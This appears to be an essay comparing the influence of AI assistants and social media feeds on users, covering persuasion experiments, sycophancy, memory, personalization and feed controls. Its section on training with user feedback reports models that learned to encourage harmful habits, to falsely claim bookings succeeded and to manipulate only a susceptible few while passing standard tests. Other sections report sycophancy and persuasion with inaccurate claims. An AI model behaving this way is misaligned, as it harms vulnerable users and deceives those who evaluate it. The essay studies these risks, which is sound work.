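A large shift in a survey means little unless we know how far ordinary persuasion would have moved the same people. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) compared chatbots with a campaign video of 30 to 60 seconds arguing that illegal immigrants should be eligible for lower, in-state college fees. The video raised the share of people in favour by 13.5 percentage points, while conversations with four models from 2025 raised it by an average of 20.3 points. An earlier study by some of the same researchers found no significant difference between Claude 3.5, an older model, and campaign adverts.

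Chen and colleagues also found that telling a model to use facts does not always make it more persuasive. The instruction made Claude and Grok slightly more persuasive but reduced GPT-4.1's effect from 17.1 to 12.7 points. The 27% gain in the British experiments is therefore an average for the models tested there and does not hold for every model.

Human experts no longer match the best models at persuasion in text conversations. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, recruited 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. The debaters chose the issues, had about eight hours of paid research time and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. They moved people 8.3 points, and the AI systems moved people 4.6 points further. Even after the debaters had practised against the AI and studied what it would have said in their place, the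 AI remained 4.1 points ahead.

The AI's advantage seems to come from speed. It wrote almost 300 words per reply with no noticeable delay, while a debater took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI to similar lengths and speeds, its factual claims fell from about 37 to 12 per conversation, and it did no better than the coached debaters. This is somewhat reassuring about the models' rhetoric, which evidently isn't irresistible, but less so about assistants in practice, because they normally write at full speed.

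The same researchers surveyed people again in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations. The AI's effect on attitudes had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4, which was too small to detect. In a separate experiment, AI persuaded people to donate an extra 21 pence of a £1 bonus to Save the Children, while professional fundraisers persuaded them to donate about 7 pence extra. After four and a half months, neither the AI nor the fundraisers had a detectable effect on a new donation.

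### Why nobody can simply compare the numbers

The studies differ in so many ways that dividing one result by another would be meaningless.

| Study | What people experienced | Duration | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guess and colleagues | Ranking switched off | Three months | No significant change in attitudes |
| Gauthier and colleagues | Ranking switched on | Seven weeks | 4.7 to 7.4 points on particular questions |
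| Piccardi and colleagues | Fewer hostile posts | One week | 2.1 degrees warmer towards the other party |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2025 | A model arguing for one position | Nine minutes | 9.4 points immediately afterwards |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026 | A model arguing for one position | 14 minutes | 12.9 points immediately, 1.9 after five to ten months |

The persuasion experiments asked people about the position the model had just argued for, while the feed experiments asked about subjects that may have come up rarely or never in a person's feed. Views on some of these subjects are also much harder to change than a view on one policy. The choice of question affects the results for assistants too. *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion* (Bailey and Torres, 2025) describes an experiment in which a chatbot that favoured Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters only 3.9 points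 towards her.

The comparison groups also differ. People in the persuasion studies had either a persuasive conversation or none. In the feed studies, both groups kept using social media, so the results measure the effect of one ranking method compared with another, not the total effect of what people read there.

Most importantly, the models had instructions to persuade. A feed doesn't argue for a position, and its posts promote many different views, so their effects partly cancel out. An assistant asked to check a spreadsheet doesn't argue for a position either.

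Whether the feed or the conversation has the larger effect can depend on when attitudes are measured. On X, turning on feed ranking shifted an overall index of political attitudes by 0.12 standard deviations after seven weeks. If answers on the British 0–100 scale have a standard deviation of 30, which is only a guess, a conversation moved people 0.43 standard deviations at once, more than three times the feed's effect, but only 0.06 after several months, half the feed's effect. However, X's users were still reading their feeds when they answered, and nobody has tested how much the shift would have faded after they stopped.

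The fairest comparisons test a conversation and a single message in the same experiment. GPT-4.5 in conversation was about 1.5 times as persuasive as its own written argument, and the newer chatbots were about 1.5 times as persuasive as the immigration video. This suggests that assistants are somewhat more persuasive than the kind of content people see in a feed. But people see feed posts far more often. Participants in Piccardi's study viewed an average of 158 posts a day, while most people probably wouldn't spend fifteen minutes every day arguing about politics with a chatbot. Nobody yet knows whether the effects of repeated conversations add up.

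### Approval rewards agreement more than persuasion

The persuasion studies tested models that were asked to change people's minds, so they don't show that approval training leads models to do this unasked. Hackenburg's most effective reward model predicted changes of opinion, whereas RLHF rewards the responses people prefer, which are often those that agree with them.

*Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (2026) describes experiments in which people discussed policy issues of their choice with a chatbot that did not behave as they expected a partisan to. They became less hostile to the other side, although their views on the issues stayed the same. But such conversations may not be the kind users like, which would make them hard to sustain. An assistant trained on those users' ratings would probably learn to challenge them less.

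Training on approval can still reward persuasion. When a user has no opinion for the assistant to agree with, a convincing answer may earn a high rating whichever side it takes. The experiments on misled raters suggest that raters may also reward an assistant for convincing them that a faulty answer is correct. Persuasive answers may have other qualities that people like, too. In the 2026 debating experiments, people felt just as strongly that they had learned a lot when claims were inaccurate as when they were accurate, and someone who feels well informed is likely to give a good rating.

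The March 2025 version of GPT-4o was probably GG, the version OpenAI restored after withdrawing HH. Hackenburg and colleagues found the March version more persuasive and much less accurate than its predecessor, although the two were thought to be about the same size. This suggests that OpenAI's post-training made the difference. OpenAI has not disclosed everything it changed, so outsiders cannot tell whether the reward for approval was responsible.

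People outside the training process can also instruct an assistant to persuade users, which is dangerous even if approval training does not make it try to persuade anyone. In Chen's first experiment, the chatbots agreed to argue for the assigned position in every conversation. A campaign, an advertiser or the developer itself could write such an instruction, and the user might never see it.

### Expert opinion or the user's own opinion

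The philosopher Dan Williams made a more hopeful argument in March 2026, that assistants draw people towards expert opinion while social media draws them towards the fringes. *Can AI save the integrity of our news systems?* (Roper, 2026) quotes his view that language models "shift influence back towards expert opinion", whereas social media moved power from experts to the public.

Later that month, the Financial Times published an analysis that supports this, Burn-Murdoch's *Social media is populist and polarising; AI may be the opposite*. He used survey data to show that the radical left and the radical right are both over-represented among people who post about politics. He then had popular chatbots discuss political subjects with simulated users. Grok drew conversations towards the centre-right, and GPT, Gemini and DeepSeek drew them towards the centre-left. All of them tended to move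 hardliners on both sides towards more moderate views, even when the chatbot had information about the user's political position.

Commercial incentives may explain the contrast. According to Hvylya, a Ukrainian news site that summarized the analysis, Burn-Murdoch argues that AI companies compete to offer accurate tools and can face liability for harmful answers, while platforms such as TikTok reward sensational posts. An assistant also doesn't depend on people who feel strongly enough to post.

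The analysis has a serious weakness, which James Rosen-Birch pointed out in UnHerd (2026). The users were language models, and the analysis did not measure how far real people would move. It took a weighted average, giving 80% of the weight to the user's original opinion and 20% to the chatbot's response. On a scale from 0 to 100,

new opinion = 0.8 × old opinion + 0.2 × chatbot's response.

Suppose a user's opinion starts at 95. A chatbot that answers at 60 moves him to 88, a more flattering one that answers at 85 moves him to 93, and one that matches his opinion leaves him at 95. Under this formula, a chatbot can make someone more extreme only by being more extreme than he is. The formula therefore cannot represent one of the main dangers of sycophancy, which is that agreement can harden a view.

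Burn-Murdoch based the 20% on the persuasion research in Science. The figure has some basis, since people who initially disagreed moved about 15 points on average, a fifth of the way to full agreement for someone who starts at 25 out of 100. But, as Rosen-Birch points out, those models were meant to persuade people. The useful finding that remains is about chatbots' responses, which were on average more moderate than the opinions of the hardliners they were answering.

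Experiments on people give this argument some support. *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes* reports a randomized trial in which 1,968 people talked to GPT-4. The model could weaken their political attitudes but not strengthen them. If a deliberate attempt to strengthen views fails, a little flattery may not strengthen them much either. However, GPT-4 is an old model, and a short experiment can't show what months of agreement would do.

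Assistants also appear to influence people who never wanted a debate. Yale University's *AI's hidden bias* (2026) describes a study in which chatbots' summaries of historical events shifted readers' social and political opinions, though nobody had told the chatbots to persuade. Dolan (2026) reports that this can happen even when the facts are accurate. A summary has to leave most things out, and what it keeps can favour one side.

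Sycophancy is the strongest evidence against the expert-consensus argument. Even capable assistants often gave in when Pulipaka and colleagues had a simulated user keep pressing them. This is compatible with Burn-Murdoch's findings, because an assistant may give a moderate, expert-aligned answer to a neutral question and then drift towards the user's view once the user states it and insists on it. If so, assistants will inform people who are curious but confirm the views of people who are already sure, who probably need correction more.

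### When persuasive power helps users

Persuasion can help or harm people, depending on how often the assistant is right compared with the person it is persuading. The man with the weak business plan would be better off if his assistant talked him out of it, and on reflection he would probably be grateful.

A simple model makes this precise. Suppose a question has two possible answers, and users already have the right one with probability h. The assistant argues for the right answer with probability a, whatever the user thinks, and it wins over a share s of the people who disagree with it. It corrects s × a × (1 − h) of all users and misleads s × (1 − a) × h of them. Subtracting one from the other gives

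net share of users who gain = s(a − h).

Persuasive power therefore multiplies the difference between the assistant's accuracy and the user's. The table assumes that users are right 70% of the time.

| What the assistant argues for | How often it is right | Net gain per 100 users if it persuades 20% of those who disagree | If it persuades 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| The answer with the best evidence | 90% | +4 | +8 |
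| A position chosen without regard to the truth | 50% | −4 | −8 |
| Whatever the user already believes | 70% | 0 | 0 |

In the model, right and wrong arguments are equally persuasive. This is close to the result of the debating experiments, where accurate and inaccurate claims had about the same association with changes of opinion. People could also barely tell when an AI was making things up. The correlation between a persuader's share of inaccurate claims and people's suspicion that it had lied was only 0.05. Listeners therefore provide little protection against false claims, so the assistant's accuracy has to come from its training and instructions.

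The sycophantic assistant in the last row always agrees, so it never misleads users who were right, but it leaves 30 people in every 100 with a mistake that a better assistant might have corrected, and may make them more confident in it. This loss grows as assistants become more accurate. If assistants were right 99% of the time while users stayed at 70%, an honest assistant that persuaded 40% of those who disagreed with it would correct almost 12 more users in every 100 than it misled, while one that always agreed would still correct none.

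A single feed item is less able than an assistant to change what a reader believes, for better or worse, because it cannot answer the reader's next objection. But a feed can change whom people follow, and so what they read for months afterwards. One conversation with an assistant run for a paying campaign is more dangerous than one feed item. In ordinary use, when nobody has told it what to argue for, an assistant trained on human approval is more likely to fail by leaving a user's mistaken belief uncorrected.

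## Fitting the output to one person

Feeds and assistants both adapt to each user. A feed selects different posts for each person, while an assistant can write each person a different answer, changing the argument, the tone and what it leaves out. This makes assistants better at teaching and advising, but it also means that training on approval can teach them to treat gullible users worse than everyone else.

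### Matching tastes and reading words

X's software looks for posts by strangers that a user may like by comparing the user with each post numerically. According to the trade site PPC Land, one neural network turns the user's features and past engagement into a vector, which is a list of numbers, and another turns each post into a vector. The software then multiplies the two lists number by number, adds up the products and retrieves the posts with the highest totals, according to ByteByteGo's *The Algorithm That Powers Your X (Twitter) Post*.

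Suppose each list had only two numbers, one for cooking and one for football. For a user at (0.9, 0.2), a post about bread at (0.8, 0.1) would score 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74. A match report at (0.1, 0.9) would score 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.27, so the feed would rank the bread post higher. Real lists are much longer, and their numbers have no such labels. Everyone who sees the bread post reads the same words, however well the feed matches posts to users.

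An assistant learns about people mostly from what they write. A man who asks how to tell his wife that he has already quit his job reveals his situation, his worry and perhaps the answer he hopes for. The assistant can respond to all three in one reply. If he objects, its next answer can be gentler or drop the point he disliked.

Assistants may also remember earlier conversations. According to *PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026), ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini usually store facts about a user as short written statements and add them to the model's input when a new conversation starts. The model processes a memory such as "the user is vegetarian" like any other text.

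Nearly everyone who uses a given assistant talks to a model with the same weights, so training on approval changes it for all of them. This training can teach the model a general rule, such as reassuring anyone who seems anxious, but it doesn't teach the model about a particular user. The model picks up signs that this user is anxious from the conversation or from saved memory. X's feed-ranking networks work in much the same way, with shared weights and each user's history as an input.

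Developers could go further and train a model on each person's preferences separately. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) argues for learning what each person wants instead of an average. It also acknowledges that such a model could learn which arguments and emotional appeals work best on each person and gradually shift what people want.

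### How training can single out a few users

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested whether training a model on users' ratings would lead it to exploit those users (*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*). They started with Llama 3 8B, an open model that already had safety training, and used four settings.

| Setting | Situation | What the model learned to do |
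|---|---|---|
| Therapy talk | The user wants support for a harmful habit | Encourage the habit |
| Booking help | The booking tool fails, but the user can't see this | Claim that it had made the booking, or talk the user out of the trip |
| Advice | The user wonders whether to try something harmful, such as smoking | Leave out the drawbacks |
| Politics | The user's question reveals an opinion | Agree strongly, however extreme the opinion |

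A second language model played the user and rated each response from 1 to 10. After each round, the researchers treated the top-rated sixteenth of the conversations as thumbs-up feedback and the bottom sixteenth as thumbs-down. They trained the model on both groups, then repeated the process with new conversations. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. When one simulated user, a pharmacist with a lottery habit, was thinking of selling medicine from her pharmacy to pay for tickets, the trained model called her plan clever.

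Most real people would probably not reward a therapist for this, so the researchers made only some of the therapy users susceptible. The model could read a short description of each user, which presented susceptible users as gullible or dependent on the chatbot and the others as independent. Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, the model learned to encourage their harmful habits while behaving well with everyone else.

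Suppose susceptible users give a reward of 0.9 if the assistant manipulates them and 0.5 if it doesn't, while other users give 0.2 and 0.6 respectively.

| Whom the assistant manipulates | Average reward |
|---|---|
| Everyone | 0.02 × 0.9 + 0.98 × 0.2 = 0.214 |
| Nobody | 0.02 × 0.5 + 0.98 × 0.6 = 0.598 |
| Only the susceptible 2% | 0.02 × 0.9 + 0.98 × 0.6 = 0.606 |

An assistant that had to treat everyone alike would earn the most reward by manipulating nobody. If it can tell users apart, it gains another 0.008 in average reward by manipulating only the few who reward manipulation. That gain is tiny, but training acts on individual conversations, and in each conversation with a susceptible user the reward rises from 0.5 to 0.9. Training on the other 98% of conversations doesn't discourage this, because the assistant behaves well in them.

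Training on only the best and worst conversations can make the effect stronger. If the manipulated 2% gave the highest ratings, their conversations would make up almost a third of the top sixteenth. The developer would see the average rating rise from 0.598 to 0.606, which looks like a slight improvement, and an A/B test based on ratings would favour the manipulative version.

With these rewards, manipulating a user increases the assistant's expected reward only if that user is more likely than not to be susceptible. Only one user in 50 is susceptible, so the assistant needs a clue that is more than 49 times as common among susceptible users as among the rest. A long memory and a more capable model both make such clues easier to find.

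The clue can be unrelated to gullibility. In follow-up tests with equal numbers of susceptible and other users, Williams and colleagues removed the descriptions of character and gave the two groups different favourite colours. The model learned to manipulate users who liked red. When the opening messages contained no clue, the model had to rely on users' later replies to distinguish the groups and made more mistakes, behaving harmfully in 75% of conversations with susceptible users and 20% of those with others.

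A model usually has no information about the hired rater who will judge its response, so it can learn only tricks that work on raters in general. Users' own ratings are a more dangerous reward in this respect, because the model has information about the person giving the rating and can learn to tailor its tricks to them.

The researchers' safeguards only partly worked. Adding ordinary safety examples had little effect, even when they made up 75% of the training data. Using another model to remove harmful conversations helped in some settings, but the booking assistant switched from lying about bookings to talking people out of making them.

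### What simulated users can and cannot prove

The experiments show that training can find and exploit a small group of users, but they don't show that this has happened in a real product. Williams and colleagues chose settings where they expected trouble, and their instructions to the rating model determined which users enjoyed being manipulated. They also acknowledge that some features were unrealistic, such as a booking tool that always failed and users who had a good experience after taking harmful advice, which raised their later ratings. Nobody knows what share of real users would reward such behaviour, though the researchers argue that a very small share would be enough for training to produce it.

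Real ratings are also much scarcer. If users rated responses as rarely as they give hearts on Meta's assistant, a million responses would get around 1,000 ratings, and perhaps 20 of those would come from a susceptible 2% of users. That might be too few for a model to learn from, although large companies collect far more than a million responses.

Feeds also tailor their output to individuals. Someone who lingers over betting videos will get more of them, and nobody else will notice. But a feed chooses from existing videos, and none is likely to address a pharmacist's plan or her doubts about it.

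### Personal details add little to persuasion

Personal information added very little to the persuasiveness of AI models in the British experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, although many people fear that assistants will use it to change people's minds. The researchers gave the model a participant's opinion and the reasons for it, trained models on personalized conversations, and used a reward model that was also given facts such as age and party. None of these methods added more than one point to the persuasive effect in any study.

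Other results are mixed. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) cites an experiment in which GPT-4 beat human debaters when it had demographic details about the people it was talking to. In *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale* (2026), personalized donation appeals raised more money than generic ones in one study but not in another. Appeals tailored to a different sort of person than the recipient consistently did worse than generic ones.

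The British result measures only the value of extra personal information. Models without that information could still respond to each participant's replies, so the comparison leaves out adaptation within a conversation. The study also tested persuasion, and personal information is much more useful for agreeing with people than for persuading them.

### How memory encourages agreement

For *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025), Jain, Park and colleagues collected two weeks of real chatbot conversations from 38 students, about 90 messages per student. They had five models give advice on personal disputes, with and without this history, and checked whether the advice pointed out any fault on the user's part. Giving the model a memory profile of the student increased excessive agreement by 45% in Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33% in Claude Sonnet 4 and 16% in GPT-4.1 Mini. GPT-5.1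 showed no significant change.

*From Preference Data to Personalization* reports a larger test by Meta's researchers, using invented users and 14 models. Putting a one-paragraph profile of the user just before a question raised the rate of inappropriate agreement in every model, by seven points on average. The increase ranged from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A profile of somebody else made little difference, so the models were responding to the match between the profile and the question, not just to extra text.

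Part of the problem is what memory systems keep. In *Recalling Too Well*, Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues (2026) wrote conversations in which a user expresses a misconception, passed them through three commercial memory systems, and then asked models related questions. The table shows how often GPT-5.2 switched from an answer it had got right without any context to the one that fitted the user's misconception.

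| What GPT-5.2 received with the question | Science and medicine | Moral dilemmas |
|---|---|---|
| The whole earlier conversation | 1.1% | 5.7% |
| Memories from Mem0 | 3.5% | 41.2% |
| Memories from MemOS | 2.6% | 34.3% |
| Memories from Zep | 3.7% | 18.1% |

Keeping the whole conversation did much less damage than keeping a summary of it. Bensal and colleagues think this is because the memory systems keep snippets of what the user said and drop the context that corrected it. After the talk about the weak business plan, a system like this might store the user's confidence in his plan but not the assistant's warning, so the assistant would see only his confidence when they talk again next month.

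Memory can also correct the model. When the user had been right, the stored memories fixed 72% to 87% of the models' wrong answers on moral questions and 38% to 43% on science. When a mistaken user had admitted the error during the conversation, the sycophancy rate on moral questions with Mem0 fell from 42.1% to 6.9%. Memory thus shifts the assistant's answers towards what the user last seemed to believe, whether or not it is true.

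In the *PersistBench* tests of 18 models, the median failure rate for memory-induced sycophancy was 97%. This is a poor estimate of the rate in ordinary use, because the researchers searched for cases that made models fail and counted a failure if any one of three responses was sycophantic. To reduce sycophancy, they tried passing on only the memories most similar to the question. The sycophancy failure rate fell from 88% to 14%, but the rate of failing to use helpful memories rose from 20% to 97%. An instruction that included a warning never to treat the user's beliefs as facts gave a better balance between the two.

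These studies tested finished models, so none of them isolates the effect of approval training. They show how much a short profile can change an answer, and so how much variation would be available for training on users' ratings to act on.

### When political groups train different assistants

Shared weights offer some protection, because feedback from people who disagree partly cancels out. This protection weakens if people with different politics choose different assistants. *Political Sorting Can Drive AI Models Apart Through User Feedback* (Törnberg, Heseltine and colleagues, 2026) draws on an experiment with 1,884 Americans. Republicans were more likely than Democrats to pick Grok and less likely to pick Claude, even when participants earned money for accurate answers.

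The team then trained pairs of identical models on simulated feedback. One copy's audience was 90% Democrats and 10% Republicans, and the other's was the reverse. On new questions that divide the parties, the two copies gave different answers 12% of the time for Mistral 7B, 21% for GPT-OSS 20B and 41% for Qwen2.5 1.5B. In every run, each copy leaned on average towards its own audience. With gentler training, the figure was only 3% to 4% for the two models tested. Mixing the audiences also reduced disagreement. In a smaller Qwen model, it fell from 31.9% with separate feedback to 3.8% when both copies learned from the whole population.

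A simulation with 5,000 users and four assistants combined the two steps. Users chose an assistant that suited their politics, and each assistant learned from its users. Small initial differences grew, but only when users cared enough about politics and the assistants responded strongly enough to feedback. The 90% split is deliberately extreme, and Törnberg and colleagues did not test whether people would switch assistants because of the differences such feedback creates.

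An assistant trained on everyone's pooled feedback can still tell each side what it likes. In another experiment, the team trained models on a balanced mixture of feedback that stated each user's party. Mistral 7B then gave Democrats and Republicans different answers to 19% to 24% of new questions, while Qwen2.5 1.5B did so on 3% to 4%. The researchers trained each model once, so the difference between the models may not be reliable. But as in the therapy experiment, Mistral learned to give different types of users different answers using one set of weights.

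### Better teaching and advice

An assistant can be more useful when it knows the user. One that remembers someone's bad knee can write a safe running plan without asking about injuries, and one that knows what a student already understands can skip that material.

*Effective Personalized AI Tutors via LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (Chung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence, from a five-month programming course in ten Taipei high schools. Students were randomly assigned either a fixed series of practice problems or one that adapted to each student, and both groups had the same chatbot. The adaptive system estimated how well a student had mastered the topic, partly from their questions to the chatbot and changes to their code, and used this to choose the difficulty of the next problem. Among the 770 students in the analysis, those with the adaptive series scored 0.15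 standard deviations higher on a written exam taken without AI.

This system combined the two kinds of personalization. It read students' words, as an assistant does, and used them to choose from a stock of existing problems, as a feed does. It was meant to help students learn rather than to win their approval, so the chatbot avoided giving answers until a student had made a serious effort, which a student in a hurry might well have rated poorly. Chung and colleagues found signs that the gains came from greater engagement, so engagement can be good when the system has a worthwhile goal.

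Other trials support AI tutoring in general but do not isolate the effect of tailoring. In *StudentBench* (2026), AI and human tutors produced equivalent gains on the GRE, an American exam for graduate school admission. In *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025), which studied 165 British pupils, those whose human tutors supervised an AI's messages solved 66.2% of new problems, compared with 60.7% for those with human tutors alone. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, found that undergraduates who used AI as a tutor kept their gains a week later, while the gains faded for those who had it write for them.

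For personal advice, the effects of tailoring seem smaller. In a study by Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026), *Tailored to you*, 992 people discussed relationships with a chatbot once a day for five days. Some chatbots had access to the earlier sessions, some had a profile from a questionnaire, and some had neither. How close people felt to the chatbot and how competent they thought it was depended more on repeated use than on personalization, although personalization did affect how they shared information and sought advice. Five days may be too short for a chatbot's memory to matter much.

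### What outsiders can check

Feeds are easier to audit than assistants. xAI's *x algorithm* (2026) describes a version of X's software, released in May, that outsiders can run with a model xAI has already trained. Researchers can also collect the posts volunteers see and compare them with those the software passed over.

An assistant's answers are private, and there is no shared pool of posts to compare them with. Many tests also use the developer interface (API), which lacks a real user's history. *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (2026) cites evidence that the same question can get a different answer in a real user's personalized session. Outsiders can learn something from what assistants reveal about their memories. For *FORGETMENOT* (2026), researchers read the memory lists that some assistants show their users and asked the assistants what they remembered.

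Auditors of assistants have one advantage over auditors of feeds, because they can invent a user in a few lines of text. Meta's researchers measured the effect of a profile directly by giving the same model the same question with different profiles. A similar test of a feed would require accounts with long, realistic histories. But auditors of assistants have to guess which details matter, and few would think to vary a user's favourite colour.

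Average scores are little help in finding such behaviour. If 2% of users are susceptible, a test with 100 randomly chosen users would include about two of them, too few to change the average much. Williams and colleagues ran standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity on the model that targeted 2% of users, and it scored no worse than before training. The developer has a much better chance of finding the behaviour, because it can read the conversations that earned the high ratings.

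Tailoring is therefore more dangerous in assistants than in feeds when the reward comes from users' own ratings and the model can tell users apart. More capable models will need fewer clues to tell them apart. Developers can keep most of the benefits of memory if they base the reward on ratings from hired raters, about whom the model has no information, and on measures such as exam results, which don't rise just because a student enjoyed the lesson.

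## Telling the system what one wants

People can tell an assistant what they want as well as rate its responses. Someone with a business plan can ask for the three most likely reasons it will fail, then ask for a more critical answer if the first seems too mild. Someone who dislikes their feed, however, has mostly had to scroll past unwanted posts and hope the software drew the right conclusion. The ability to make direct requests is the strongest reason to expect less harm from assistants than from feeds, because a written request often reflects what a person wants after some thought.

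According to a Knight First Amendment Institute guide to feed algorithms, platforms could ask people after every item whether they liked it, but none is known to do so. TikTok shows one video at a time and waits for a swipe, so the company learns exactly how long each person watched, but not whether a viewer with an exam the next day wishes he had stopped an hour earlier.

### Requests, standing instructions and wishes about wants

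People can tell an assistant what they want from one response, what they want from all its responses, or what they would like to want.

| Kind of wish | Example for an assistant | Nearest equivalent on a feed |
|---|---|---|
| Request for this response | "List the weak points of this plan." | Searching for a video |
| Standing instruction | "Always tell me about flaws before strengths." | Muting a topic |
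| Wish about one's own wants | "I want to care less about praise." | Asking for less of something one keeps watching |

A request about a single response is the easiest to satisfy, and the user can see at once whether the assistant followed it. Standing instructions, such as the custom instructions that users can write for ChatGPT, are added to every new conversation, so they also have to work when the user is in a different mood.

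Philosophers call a wish about one's own wants a second-order desire. Such a desire can conflict with what the person currently enjoys. Someone who wants to care less about praise still likes getting it, so his ratings will favour it. A system that learns only from his reactions will give him more praise.

These wishes can also conflict. Suppose the man has told his assistant always to criticize his plans, and one evening he writes, "Please just tell me it's good." He may have given the instruction for moments like this, when he is tempted to avoid criticism, or he may have had a terrible day and need some kindness. The assistant can remind him of his instruction and ask which he wants. But he will rate the response that same evening, so training on his ratings favours his latest request over his earlier instruction.

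### How well the buttons on feeds work

Feeds have controls, and some work if people use them persistently. In *When 'For You' Isn't For You*, Kaplan, Patel and colleagues (2026) tested TikTok's controls with automated accounts. Each account searched for cooking, fitness or sports betting, watched 25 of the results and then went through 200 videos in its feed, watching only those on its topic. Betting videos made up 44.5% of the betting account's feed, compared with 1.5% for an account that skipped everything.

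The researchers then copied these viewing histories to new accounts to try different reactions from the same starting point. In one test, cooking videos filled 30.5% of the feed on accounts that kept watching them, 16% on accounts that skipped them all, and 4.75% on accounts that marked each one "Not interested". The last figure was about as low as on accounts with no interest in cooking. However, users have to press and hold a video or open the share menu to find the "Not interested" button.

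Next, some of the accounts went back to watching their topic. Kaplan and colleagues counted a relapse when such an account got significantly more of the topic than a matching account that kept rejecting it. Accounts that had only skipped videos relapsed in 11 of 15 runs, and accounts that had used the button relapsed in 5 of 15. Betting returned less often than cooking or fitness. But someone trying to stop betting most needs the feed to follow their earlier wish during a lapse, and in some runs the new viewing overrode that wish.

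Two studies of YouTube's "Not interested" button got very different results. *How to Train Your YouTube Recommender to Avoid Unwanted Videos* (2023) used 139 automated accounts that each watched 40 videos on one subject, such as right-wing politics, and then tried to remove that subject from their recommendations. Pressing the button up to 40 times cut the subject's share of homepage recommendations by 88% on average, but no method significantly changed the recommendations beside a video. Mozilla's *Does this button work?* studied 22,722 volunteers and found that the button prevented only 11% of unwanted recommendations. The most effective control, "Don't recommend channel", prevented 43%.

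The studies measured different things, since Mozilla counted videos similar to ones a volunteer had already rejected. Persistence probably also explains much of the gap, because an automated account programmed with one interest presses the button every time, unlike a person with many interests who presses it when annoyed.

Many people don't know these controls exist. In a survey that accompanied the test with automated accounts, 56% of respondents had heard of "Not interested" and 35% of "Don't recommend channel". About four in five of those who knew of either button had used it to remove unwanted recommendations. Far fewer people use such controls regularly. Most platforms at the workshop that Cunningham and colleagues describe said that at most a few percent of their users do, though one had raised participation as much as tenfold with measures such as reminders.

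Defaults can have an even larger effect. Cunningham and colleagues quote an internal Meta document from 2021 about hiding the number of likes on posts. When people had to turn this setting on, 0.72% did so, but when it was on by default, 35% left it on.

### How a sentence can change a ranking

A button can reject a video but can't explain what was wrong with it. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *CTRL-Rec*, developed a way for users to influence a ranking with a written request, such as "I want to see posts that are funny and witty but not mean". It works in five steps:

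1. A language model writes many requests that users might plausibly make, including passing moods, permanent rules and hopes for self-improvement.
2. Another language model judges how well particular items fit each request. For a version that recommends films, the researchers collected 220,000 such examples.
3. The developer trains two networks to imitate these judgements by turning requests and items into lists of numbers, much as X does to match users with posts.
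4. When someone types a request, the software converts it into numbers and compares it with every item. This is fast because it has converted the items in advance.
5. The software adds the predicted fit to the usual ranking score.

In the notation used earlier for X's feed, the new score is

S = Σ wₖ pₖ + w_r v

where v is how well the item fits the request and w_r is the weight of the request. Because the software can compare the request with the whole catalogue, it can find items that the feed would never have considered. Re-sorting the 1,700 or so posts that X gathers for a user wouldn't help if none of them fitted.

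The effect depends heavily on the weight. In their experiments, Carroll and colleagues got better results by ranking films separately by engagement and by fit with the request, then averaging each film's two ranks. The table shows an example with two invented films. Lower numbers are better.

| Film | Place by engagement | Place by request | Average if the request has half the weight | Average if it has 99.5% |
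|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 4,000 | 2,005 | 3,980 |
| B | 9,000 | 20 | 4,510 | 65 |

Film B fits the request far better, but it ranks above Film A only if the request has enough weight. In their user test, Carroll and colleagues gave the request a weight of 99.5%, so one place in the request ranking counted as much as 199 places in the engagement ranking. The test therefore shows what happens when a system ranks almost entirely by the request. A company that earns money from engagement might choose a much lower weight.

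The test had 19 participants, all users of the film site Letterboxd. They spent eight minutes looking for films using filters for genre and decade, and another eight using the same filters plus written requests. The first four measures in the table are ratings out of 7.

| Measure | Filters only | Filters and written requests |
|---|---|---|
| Ease of expressing preferences | 3.2 | 6.2 |
| Sense of control | 4.4 | 5.4 |
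| Satisfaction with the recommendations | 4.9 | 5.7 |
| Effort | 3.4 | 3.6 (not a significant change) |
| Recommended films already watched | 15% | 5% |
| Recommended films marked "Interested" | 14% | 16% (not a significant change) |

People clearly found it easier to express themselves. The "Interested" result is weaker evidence that written requests don't reduce engagement, because a test with 19 people could easily miss a modest drop. Participants also didn't watch the films as part of the study, so nobody knows whether they would have been happy with their choices. Film enthusiasts with a task to complete are probably better at describing what they want than people who open an app when they're tired.

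One participant wrote a detailed request, then made it vaguer, explaining, "I don't want to just be given exactly what I want". People can't ask for things they have never heard of, so a system that followed only their stated preferences would take away some of the pleasure of a good feed.

### Written controls in 2026

By late 2026, several large platforms let users tell the feed what they wanted instead of only pressing buttons. Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, admitted that in a modern feed "you don't really get to tell it what you want", according to Social Media Today's *Instagram extends Your Algorithm to the main feed*. The table draws on that article, Meta's announcements *Your Algorithm, Your Words* (2026) and *New Features to Celebrate 500 Million Monthly Users on Threads* (2026), Infobae's *Estas redes sociales permiten a los usuarios elegir el contenido que verán* (2026),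 and The News International's *YouTube custom feeds could finally fix your homepage*.

| Platform | What users can do | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook | Describe in their own words what they want more or less of | Past behaviour still affects the ranking |
| YouTube | Describe a topic, type of video or mood and save it as a separate feed | Only in the United States and in English |
| Threads | Ask privately for more or less of a topic | Requests last one, three or seven days |
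| Instagram | Edit a list of topics | The list starts with topics inferred from past activity |
| TikTok | Adjust sliders for topics and filter out keywords | The sliders cover preset categories |

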